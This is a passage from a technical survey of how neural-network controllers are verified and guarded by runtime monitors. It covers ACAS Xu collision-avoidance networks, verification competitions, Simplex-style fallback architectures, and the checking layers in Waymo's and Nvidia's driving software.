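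Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the table takes up more than 2 GB, a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. At four bytes a number, the 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB.

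But a network only approximates the table. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained simplified networks of the same kind, which chose the table's advisory 97.9% of the time for turns and 94.9% of the time for climbs and descents. These percentages don't distinguish harmless disagreements, such as those between two almost equally good advisories, from disagreements that may cause a collision.

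### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues built the solver Reluplex in an early attempt to settle such questions by proof. Each neuron in the ACAS Xu networks adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. The difficulty is that 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

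To prove that a network never gives a bad output over some range of inputs, the solver searches for an input that produces one. If it finds one, the engineers have a concrete counterexample. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds. For example, take a network with two neurons, an input x between 0 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5).

Suppose the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Because x is never negative, the first neuron is always on. The second can be on or off, so the solver checks each case for a counterexample. If the second neuron is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = x, so y cannot exceed 0.5. If it is on, x is at least 0.5 and y = 1 − x, so y again cannot exceed 0.5. Neither case contains a counterexample, which proves the property. If the limit were 0.4, the solver would find a counterexample in the "off" case, such as x = 0.45.

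Reluplex delays these splits as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. The solver temporarily lets neurons hold inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others. But they also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

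Reluplex checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all 45. Of the 171 checks, counting each network separately, it proved the property in 130, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in five. The reported running times add up to about 244 hours, and one proof about a single network took 50 hours. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an intruder directly ahead. It also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

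Nearly all the violations concerned one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which meant the specification was wrong. The remaining violation was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also revealed, and the team planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues also warned that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, as most fast software does, so its answers were not fully guaranteed.

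### From correct outputs to separated aircraft

None of the ten properties concerns how far apart the aircraft end up. Suppose an intruder is dead ahead, and a network alternates every second between advising strong left and strong right. It never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property that Reluplex proved on 42 networks. But the drone's heading only swings between 0° and 3° from its original course. At 200 feet per second, the drone would move about 310 feet sideways in a minute. Researchers count a horizontal separation under 500 feet, with vertical separation also lost, as a near mid-air collision.

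Genin, Papusha and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main obstacles to verifying a neural network collision avoidance system in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. A closed-loop proof has to follow the advisories and the movement of both aircraft together, second by second.

Julian and Kochenderfer checked whether two simplified collision avoidance systems of their own were safe, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. They divided all possible encounters into small cells and used a neural network verifier to find every advisory that could occur in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories, and repeated the step until no new cells appeared. If no reachable cell contained a near-collision, the system was safe for all time.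 Because the method includes some movements that could never happen, a failed proof does not mean that a collision is possible.

The proof for the climbing system took 52.5 million verifier queries and 5.5 processor-hours. It assumed an intruder in level flight, and it held even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. The proof for the turning system took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. It guaranteed a separation of at least 1,046 feet, but only when the drone flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. It also assumed that the intruder flew straight and the drone turned at exactly the advised rate.

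Small departures from these assumptions invalidated the proof for turns. The researchers restored it for turn rates that varied by up to 0.2° per second by training new networks that alerted more often. A network that is easier to prove safe may therefore turn away from more aircraft that pose no threat, so verified learned controllers can intervene needlessly too. When the researchers allowed errors of up to 5% in the measured position, the verifier took about a hundred times as long and the proof failed. In many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right, so it might have kept reversing its advice until the aircraft met. The climbing system had a similar fault when pilots responded three seconds late. Adding a rule that blocked repeated reversals fixed that fault.

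The original 45 networks are harder to verify because they cover a wide range of speeds. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the task for ACAS Xu as proving that no unsafe state is reachable within a fixed period. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that such efforts had succeeded only for particular scenarios with few starting positions. Bak and Tran tried to cover every starting position and speed.

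They worked backwards from collisions. They divided all the states in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other into about 1.27 million groups, and for each group calculated where both aircraft must have been a second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier positions to check whether they would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or the path led back beyond the system's range of 10 nautical miles. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They replayed any collision they found this way on the original networks without rounding.

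The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder hit a slow drone even though the drone started to turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the drone was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they make the failures stronger evidence against the system because sensor error can't explain them.

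Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. But those speeds are close to the speed of sound, far above what most drones can reach. The proof also covered the rounded version of the system and checked for collisions only once a second. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found another collision in the original networks.

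The failures would have been hard to find by testing. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. A batch contained about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, but an average of only 0.07, or roughly one in 21 million encounters, when they started at different heights. Even 150 million simulations of each kind missed failures at the speeds where the backward search had found them. Finding such cases helps a developer even when a complete proof is infeasible.

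### Network verification by 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. Researchers have compared them since 2020 at VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which all the tools run on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13.

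α,β-CROWN won both times. It calculates upper and lower bounds for each neuron and passes them through the network, using a graphics processor to handle many cases at once. If the bounds on the output are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the problem and tries again. In the two-neuron example, a crude calculation shows only that y is at most 1, which doesn't prove the limit of 0.6. After the split, linear bounds show that y is at most 0.5 in both halves.

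The 2026 competition included 186 checks on the 45 ACAS Xu networks and allowed a tool six hours for all of them, or about two minutes each. Reluplex had averaged almost an hour and a half per check. These figures aren't directly comparable, because two minutes is a limit rather than a measured time and the hardware has changed, but such a short limit would have been impractical in 2017.

Progress in verifying larger networks has mostly been on narrower questions. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Each of 18 checks tested whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph could change its label, and tools had an average of 20 minutes per check. A proof that the label cannot change applies to that photograph and its near copies, and is little help in predicting how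 the network will label other photographs.

Checks of control over time use much smaller networks. One set of 80 checks concerns a simulated drone moving in two dimensions. Its designers combined the learned controller, a small network that imitates the drone's physics, and a Lyapunov function into a single network, listed as having 275 parameters. A verifier can then check whether the drone is stable by analysing that network's output. This is an advance towards closed-loop proof, but the guarantee applies to the imitation physics, so someone must still show that the imitation is accurate.

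Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain part of this pattern in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They argued that robustness verifiers are limited either by the number of neurons or by the number of inputs that may vary, concluded that existing work could not achieve provable guarantees, and recommended statistical ones instead. That seems too pessimistic for small controllers with a few numerical inputs, but reasonable for networks that interpret camera images. Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

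Verification tools are becoming easier to build. In two months, a team at Stony Brook University used the AI programming tool Claude Code to write Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026. If a small team can build a leading verifier that quickly, writing the software is unlikely to remain the part of verification that takes the most work.

Trust in the verifier is a separate problem. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the input that the tool must supply, but a reported proof comes with no similar evidence, so they generally detect a false one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding makes this harder. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on rounding in 2026, but they acknowledge that an input very close to a limit can pass or fail depending on the details of the computer's arithmetic. An aviation authority would want to know that a proof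 still applies to the software and chip in the aircraft.

### Keeping a fragment of the table

The usual Simplex design makes little sense for ACAS Xu, because the obvious fallback is the original table, and a drone that has enough memory for the whole table doesn't need the networks. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes keeping only the parts of the table where a network's output might differ from the table's.

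The researchers divided the encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table. For each box, they tried to prove that any advisory the network could give was one the table would also give there. A fast verifier that calculates rough limits settled the easy boxes, and exact solvers, including Reluplex, worked on the rest. The researchers listed the boxes that still failed, along with the matching table entries. In flight, the drone follows the table if a simple check finds that the current encounter lies in a listed box, and otherwise follows the network.

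The researchers tried this for two aircraft at the same height and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which they considered the worst case most of the time. That left 304,000 boxes. The fast verifier took about 15 minutes and the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the networks. The list of failed boxes took up 974 kB for networks of the older design and about 4 kB for networks trained to copy the table as closely as possible. At 24 bytes a box, those sizes correspond to about 40,000 and 170 failed boxes.

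Here the engineers want the network to memorise its training data, because the table it learns from is the whole specification. Engineers normally try to prevent memorisation, because it may make a network do badly on new data, but few learned controllers have so complete a specification. The drawback is the size of the input space, which has about 36.8 billion boxes with all the speeds included, some 121,000 times as many as the researchers checked.

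This design guarantees agreement with the table, not separation between aircraft, so any fault in the table remains. An earlier formal analysis of ACAS X found situations in which following the table could lead to a near mid-air collision. But aviation authorities have already recognised the table as a standard, so an applicant who proves agreement with it does not have to show that its advice is good enough.

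### Collins Aerospace's monitored networks

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, has concentrated on guarding networks that nobody has fully verified. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration based on the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269. A neural network used camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre line. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system relied on the estimate with the highest confidence, and could let the aircraft continue, slow it down or stop it.

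The option of slowing down reduced needless interventions. A slower aircraft needs less room to stop, so the network has more time to correct itself before the monitor must halt the aircraft on the runway. To test the design, the engineers deliberately used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. It steered badly, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer nevertheless asked whether engineers could always make the monitors and the fallback easier to verify than the network.

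Collision avoidance is a harder test of that question, because an aeroplane in flight can't stop. By 2022 Collins had flight-tested a collision avoidance network with runtime assurance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the design. A neural network from Boeing and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around the intruding aircraft. A monitor predicts the test aircraft's path under each plan and the intruder's path from its broadcast position. It then assesses whether each plan keeps the two aircraft far enough apart, and a selector chooses between the plans.

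The demonstration covered several encounter geometries, a moving area of bad weather and an intentionally defective network. Cofer's slides do not give the number of encounters or how often the backup took over. The tests are evidence that the design can work in a real aircraft, but they do not establish a failure rate. They also do not show how much of a learned planner's benefit would remain in busy airspace, where the monitor might intervene often.

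Collins also ran the Marabou verifier on Boeing's network. It confirmed that the network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but showed that the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Collins used the verifier to find the network's weaknesses and relied on the monitor and backup planner to contain any remaining faults.

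### Which route gives more

A closed-loop proof and a monitor both depend on what the intruder does. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when the two aircraft flew at the same speed, and they note that an intruder as manoeuvrable as the drone could chase it into a collision. No monitor could prevent that either, because the drone may have no recoverable state against such a pursuer.

When the intruder is ordinary traffic, which does not chase other aircraft, a monitor has an advantage because it has to predict only the encounter in progress, while a proof has to cover every encounter in advance. The monitor can also revise its prediction when the intruder turns. But engineers who attempt a proof learn about a failure on the ground, while they can still retrain the network, whereas a monitor might detect the same failure with only seconds left to respond.

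Computing time is not a serious obstacle for networks this small. The 227 processor-hours for the turning system would take less than two hours on a machine with as many processors as Bak and Tran's. Choosing realistic assumptions and showing that the verifier is trustworthy take more work. Runtime assurance does not require verifying the network, but the backup planner does much the same job as the network, so this approach may save little work.

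Networks were originally used to save memory. The 45 networks need about 2.4 MB, and the hybrid design adds only a few kilobytes in the case its researchers tested. A separate backup planner also uses memory, and using the full table as that planner would eliminate the saving. For this function, the most practical design uses proof to make the fallback small. Suppliers of verification tools could therefore sell to manufacturers who use runtime assurance, even if few customers want a fully verified learned controller.

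Cofer argues that a simple network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be certified even at Level A if the applicant follows a full assurance process for the learning and justifies the absence of unintended behaviour, for example by formal proof or very dense testing. He excludes networks that interpret images. He also observes that functions such as ACAS Xu, whose networks are among the easiest to prove safe, do not need machine learning, which only saves memory or computing time.

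Airlines have so far adopted the version without networks. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa, the table-based version for large crewed aircraft, has been accepted by the FAA and was approved for European airspace in March 2025. ACAS X is also moving towards use on drones. Military Aerospace's *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (April 2026) describes flight tests of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, which gave the FAA data as it finalised its certification standards. A company that wants to sell a verified network for this function has to compete both with monitored networks and with an accepted table stored on a larger memory chip.

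## An experiment with an unverified fallback: the Black-Box Simplex Architecture

A fallback as capable as Collins's backup planner can be almost as hard to prove safe as the network it backs up. In 2021 Usama Mehmood, Stanley Bak and colleagues proposed a form of Simplex that requires no safety proof for either controller. They called it the Black-Box Simplex Architecture because the monitor needs no information about how the two controllers work. The general idea is to return to the last trajectory that the system computed and found safe, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as a separate school of thought within runtime assurance. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has since drawn on the design.

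Classic Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, from every state in which it might have to take over. If the machine's physics is linear (effects are proportional to causes) and its safety limits are too, engineers can calculate a suitable fallback and monitor by solving a standard optimisation problem. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, an extended account of the design, that no direct method does this for nonlinear systems, and they blame this gap for keeping Simplex from wider use. Cars and aircraft are nonlinear, and the controllers that handle them best are often ones nobody can prove safe, such as neural networks or model-predictive control, which replans the next few seconds at every step by solving an optimisation problem.

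### One step of the algorithm

In Black-Box Simplex the fallback writes a new escape plan at every step:

1. The learned controller reads the current state and proposes a single command.
2. The fallback takes that command as given and adds further commands after it. For a car, the result might be "accelerate briefly, as proposed, then steer to the side of the road and stop".
3. The monitor predicts what would happen if the machine followed the whole plan. It approves the plan only if the machine would stay within its safety limits throughout, and could then repeat the last command forever without leaving them.
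4. An approved plan replaces the one in storage. If the monitor rejects the plan or runs out of time, it keeps the old one. The machine carries out the first command of whichever plan is now in storage, and the monitor deletes that command from the plan.

The learned controller therefore gets its way whenever the monitor approves the new plan, because its own command comes first.

The car in this example can again brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², with a check every 0.1 seconds. It is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from an obstacle, and a faulty learned controller commands full acceleration at every check. The fallback turns each command into a plan by adding full braking after it. The first plan needs 43.2 m, so the monitor approves it and the car accelerates. The second needs 44.5 m of the remaining 48.0 m, and the third needs 45.8 m of 45.9 m. The fourth would need 47.0 m, but only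 43.9 m is left. The monitor rejects it, so the car carries out the braking left in the third plan and stops about 18 cm short of the obstacle.

The car would also have stopped if the fallback had failed at the fourth step, such as by planning a swerve into a wall or by suffering a software crash and producing no plan. A bad fallback can make the machine too cautious but not unsafe, provided the monitor works correctly.

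### The safety and transparency theorems

Let xᵢ be the machine's state at step i, uᵢ the command it carries out and wᵢ a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A model f predicts the next state:

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ).

A plan is "permanently safe" from state xᵢ if the machine would always stay within the limits while following the plan and then repeating the plan's last command forever, under any disturbances within an assumed range.

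Under the safety theorem, the machine stays within its limits whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan in storage and the monitor approves only permanently safe plans. The proof is by induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start. At each step, the monitor either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan. The machine then carries out the plan's first command. The remaining commands are a permanently safe plan from the new state, because they are the rest of a course that was safe throughout, so the next step also starts with a permanently safe plan in storage.

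The starting plan is much easier to supply than a conventional fallback because it has to work from only one state. A robot at rest, for example, can stay at rest. But the theorem guarantees little, since it would still hold if the monitor rejected every plan and the robot never moved.

Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, on transparency, giving conditions under which the learned controller keeps control at every step. Each of its commands must lead to a state from which a permanently safe plan exists. The fallback must find a permanently safe plan beginning with that command whenever one exists. The monitor must approve every permanently safe plan and reject all others.

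These conditions are far stronger than those for safety. Proving that a fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists would be harder than the proof the architecture was meant to avoid. For real machines, the theorem therefore describes an ideal, and only experiments can show how often the monitor intervenes needlessly.

### Robots crossing a circle

In the first simulation, robots start at rest around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each must reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. Both controllers use model-predictive control, so neither is a neural network. The main controller steers the robots towards their targets, while the fallback pushes them out of the circle. The researchers cut the optimisation short to make both controllers give unsafe commands.

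At the eleventh step of a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the robots followed the stored plan to safety. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All 12 still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

Later experiments suggest that run was lucky. Sheikhi and colleagues repeated the crossing with different numbers of robots and measured the share that arrived within 200 steps. The share was 42% with 11 robots, 8% with 12, and zero with 13 or more, though no robots collided. The spread of the results suggests that in a typical run either every robot arrived or none did. Whenever any two robots were in danger, the monitor switched all of them to the stored plan, which drove the whole group outwards. The main controller then regained control and brought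 them back, and the same conflict recurred.

The remedy is "command blending". When a new plan fails the check, the monitor puts one robot back on its part of the stored plan, leaves the others on the new one and checks the mixture. If the mixture fails too, it puts back a second robot, and so on. In the worst case every robot ends up on the stored plan, which is already known to be safe, so the guarantee still holds. The share of robots that arrived rose from 8% to 99% with 12 robots and from zero to 94% with 13, though it fell to 59% with 16. Blending takes more computing time, because the monitor may have to run its check once for every robot.

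### Groups of F-16s

The second simulation uses a detailed model of the F-16. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The main controller is an ordinary autopilot that sends each one straight across, which would cause a collision in the middle. The fallback uses the ACAS Xu neural networks, which Bak and Tran later showed to be unsafe even for two aircraft. Each aircraft runs the networks against every other aircraft and follows the advisory for the nearest one.

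The researchers compared the full architecture with a simpler system in which the networks could override the autopilot without a monitor. In the full architecture, the monitor's limit was 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Closest approach without a monitor | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
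| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | above the limit |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced wide detours to keep the aircraft more than a mile apart. The monitor let the aircraft fly closer to their intended paths. With seven aircraft, the researchers also tried separation limits of 1,000 and 500 feet, and the system maintained those separations too. Changing the limit meant changing one number in the monitor, whereas changing it in ACAS Xu would have meant recalculating the table and retraining the networks. In the runs with seven and 15 aircraft, the group settled into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

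The results are impressive for a fallback with known faults. However, a single monitor directed all the aircraft and had access to every plan, which would not be possible in ordinary traffic.

### What engineers still have to prove

Black-Box Simplex does not require the fallback to be verified in advance, so it relies more on the monitor. Even the robot experiment shows how easily the monitor can be wrong. To decide whether a plan is permanently safe, the monitor checks that the robots stay at least 1.7 units apart while they follow it and that no two are on crossing courses at the end. This does not quite rule out later collisions, although Sheikhi and colleagues take it to. Two robots approaching each other on parallel tracks one unit apart never cross paths, but they pass much closer than 1.7 units. The published runs contain no such failure, but the safety theorem does not strictly apply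 to a monitor with this gap.

The model must also be accurate. For the F-16s, the monitor simulated a single future with no wind or sensor error, and the experiment used the same model in place of real aircraft. The claim that the system provably prevents collisions is therefore true in the simulation, where the model is exact. To allow for disturbances, the monitor would have to calculate every state that the aircraft might reach. This calculation took 2 milliseconds or less for seven robots, which were described by a linear model with 28 variables. Fifteen F-16s require a nonlinear model with 240 variables, and Sheikhi and colleagues concede that such calculations are currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

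Even the simple simulation may be too slow. The researchers' laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating 15 of them, one after another, would run less than four times faster than real time. The aircraft need about 56 seconds to reach the centre of the largest circle, and checking a plan for the next minute would take about 16 seconds. The system makes a new decision every two seconds. Fifteen processors could check the plan in about one second, but the fallback also has to simulate the aircraft to write the plan. A late check is never dangerous, because the stored plan takes over. But Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that the design is poorly suited to systems whose checks often run out of time.

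Finally, the machine needs something it can safely do forever. A car can stop at the roadside and a drone can land. The F-16s' starting plan was to fly in circles, which is safe only until the fuel runs out. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest circling to give people time to intervene.

For a manufacturer facing Level A requirements, this may still be a good trade. The monitor only has to check a plan, which is usually easier than finding one, and the manufacturer can improve or retrain the fallback without proving it again. It is less clear whether the design could be certified, because ASTM F3269 requires a trusted fallback. An applicant would have to persuade the regulator that the fallback is the monitor and its stored plan, rather than the software that writes the plans.

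### Reducing needless interventions

Part of the trouble is that the monitor checks only whether the machine could escape after one more step under the learned controller. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that this check judges the escape manoeuvre, not the course the learned controller would otherwise follow. Suppose a car's escape manoeuvre is to move two lanes over. If a vehicle in the lane between is about to block the way, the monitor makes the car change lanes while it still can, even though the car's own lane is clear.

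A method called gatekeeper reduces the problem by looking for the longest time that the main controller could continue before a safe escape. In a simulated motorway like the one described above, the main controller was in control 100% of the time with gatekeeper and 67.5% with the one-step check. In another test, a robot had to pass along a corridor swept by an obstacle moving at twice the robot's top speed, with a side pocket where it could shelter. The one-step check kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited there once and then went through. The main controller was in control 87.5% of the time with gatekeeper and 55.3% with the one-step check.

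Each of these averages covers only five trials. The method also requires the monitor to predict what the main controller will do over the next six to ten seconds. That is simple for the conventional controllers Kim and colleagues used, but for a network that steers by camera, the monitor would also have to predict the images.

A monitor may also intervene needlessly because it lacks context for what it detects. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Lui Sha, 2026) modifies a safety layer for cars that detects obstacles by laser and brakes to a halt if the learned system has missed one. The original layer has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for objects beside the road. The modified layer uses the lane markings found by the learned system, a dependence that designers of trusted components normally forbid.

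The researchers ran ten simulated drives of each kind. When the obstacle stood in a neighbouring lane, the car finished its route once with the old safety layer and seven times with the new one, with no collisions. When the obstacle stood in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it every time. Both safety layers always stopped the car in time, but it never finished the route. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the planner information about the obstacle and let it try again, and the car finished 29 of 39 drives. The researchers have not yet tested the two changes together.

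Their safety proof allows the safety layer to use a learned function only if it is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither feeds into the other. But two functions can be independent in this sense and still fail together, because of glare, for example, or a fault in a part of the network that both use. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault causes an accident directly, f₂ the chance that an unguarded obstacle-detection fault does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the chance of an accident is f₁ with the old safety layer and

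f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

with the new one. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, that is 20% against 56%, compared with 92% for a car with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because neither version guarantees anything once lane detection fails. That is logically correct, but a regulator would want to know how often the two fail together. In their main experiment, both outputs came from the same driving network.

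Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested how much a monitor's perception affects its performance. A planner steered a ball through a simulated maze containing a block that only the camera could detect. The researchers tuned three learned monitors to let through about 2% of unsafe actions, a statistical guarantee much weaker than a proof. A monitor that relied on the planner's internal summary of the image refused 30% of safe actions, because the summary left out the block. One with its own image-processing network, trained only to recognise danger, refused 16%. The ball reached 39% of its reachable goals with the first monitor, and 72% with either the second monitor or none. Collisions ended 4% of runs with the first monitor, 7% with the second and 48% with none.

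Another approach brings back the advance proof but makes it less conservative. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) worked with a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The robot has two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that recovers sooner. For each fallback, they calculated a separate recoverable region for each range of curvature, because a single region would have to be safe for every possible bend. This took about 100 minutes of computing per fallback. While the robot drives, the monitor combines only the regions for the bends ahead.

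The monitor had 50 milliseconds for each decision and took 0.028 on average and 4.13 at worst. Jäger and colleagues chose this approach partly because they expected black-box designs to miss deadlines on small onboard computers. In 1,000 simulated runs with steering faults, the robot always stayed within 1 m of its course. On average, the monitor took over when the robot was 0.439 m off course, an improvement of about a tenth over the 0.406 m and 0.392 m with either fallback alone.

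The proof did not hold on the real robot. Looking one step ahead had been enough in a simulation that matched the model exactly, but the real robot's wheels slipped and its motors responded late, and it strayed as far as 11 m from its path. Of the longer look-aheads tested, only 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within its limit in every test on circular tracks. A longer look-ahead also makes the monitor take over sooner, so the controller loses some of the freedom it had gained from the more precise regions. In three drives along an urban route, with a neural network controlling the robot and a look-ahead of 12 steps, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path and the fallback took over about once per drive, for roughly a second.

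## Driverless cars: how Waymo and Nvidia check their learned drivers

Robotaxis use learned controllers on city streets at a far larger scale than the delivery robot's three drives. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). By then the service had reached 14 cities, as Compton reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). A neural network plans each car's path, and separate software checks the plan. Waymo therefore probably has more experience than anyone else in running something like runtime assurance around a learned controller.

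The chip maker Nvidia sells a similar arrangement to carmakers, starting with the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The CLA is at Level 2, so its driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The driver may therefore catch a bad plan that the checker misses. A Waymo robotaxi doesn't have this backup because it is at Level 4, which means no human has to be ready to drive within its service area.

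### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes the learned driver. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects and a more abstract summary of the scene. A second, built with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual situations. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round if a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane is clear. A third network, the "World Decoder", uses the results to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. An onboard validation layer then checks those trajectories.

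Waymo described the layer in more detail in August 2026, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

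It is hard to tell from this how much of the checker is learned. Simple arithmetic can show whether a trajectory needs more braking than the tyres can provide. But the risk of a collision may depend on what a cyclist does next, which nobody can write down as a formula. Waymo could use conventional code for the arithmetic and a learned prediction for the cyclist, in which case engineers could still prove part of the checker correct. Or it could have trained a network to judge the whole trajectory. That would keep the arrangement of a Simplex system but lose the simple, proven part that Sha's argument depends on, because the checker would be hard to verify for the same reasons as the driver.

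A learned checker can still be useful, but how useful depends on how often it fails in the same scenes as the driver. Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 miles and the checker misses 1% of dangerous trajectories. If their failures are independent, one gets through about every million miles. If the checker fails in one in ten of the scenes where the driver fails, one gets through about every 100,000 miles.

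Waymo calls the layer independent, but its own description suggests that the layer may depend on the learned driver. The World Decoder, which is part of the learned driver, produces signals for validating trajectories. Waymo also says the learned model's object list is used for safety validation on the road. If the model failed to detect a pedestrian, a checker that relied on this list would approve a path through the pedestrian. The layer may have its own perception, but neither account mentions any.

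Neither of Waymo's two accounts explains what the car does after a rejection. It might choose another trajectory, pull over or stop in its lane. The choice matters because a stationary car can block a road or make an accident worse, as later incidents involving Waymo and its former rival Cruise show. The accounts also contain no proof about the validation layer and no figure for how often it intervenes.

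Waymo has published much more about its testing. It simulates tens of billions of miles of driving, with surrounding traffic that reacts to the car. A learned "Critic" flags poor driving in simulation and on the road, and engineers use what it finds to retrain the driver. Before releasing new software, the company applies twelve criteria for the "absence of unreasonable risk", which it published in the hope of guiding the rest of the industry (Waymo, 2025). This is a serious process, but the driver, the simulator and the Critic are all built from the same foundation model, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the driving and the tests.

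### Nvidia's two stacks

Nvidia's DRIVE AV software runs two stacks, each a full set of software for turning sensor data into driving decisions. One is end-to-end, meaning that a learned model turns sensor data directly into a trajectory. The other is "classical", with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. According to Nvidia's launch announcement, the end-to-end stack handles the core driving, while the classical stack provides redundancy and guardrails.

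In the interview *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute*, Xinzhou Wu, who holds that post, explained that the classical stack checks every trajectory from the learned model, at every frame, on a computer in the car. Engineers can verify each of the stack's components under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety. Ksenia Se, who rode in a CLA with Nvidia's Ali Kani for the newsletter Turing Post, gives the example of a junction with a "no right on red" sign. The learned model might detect a gap in the traffic and propose a turn, but the classical stack would block it because of the sign.

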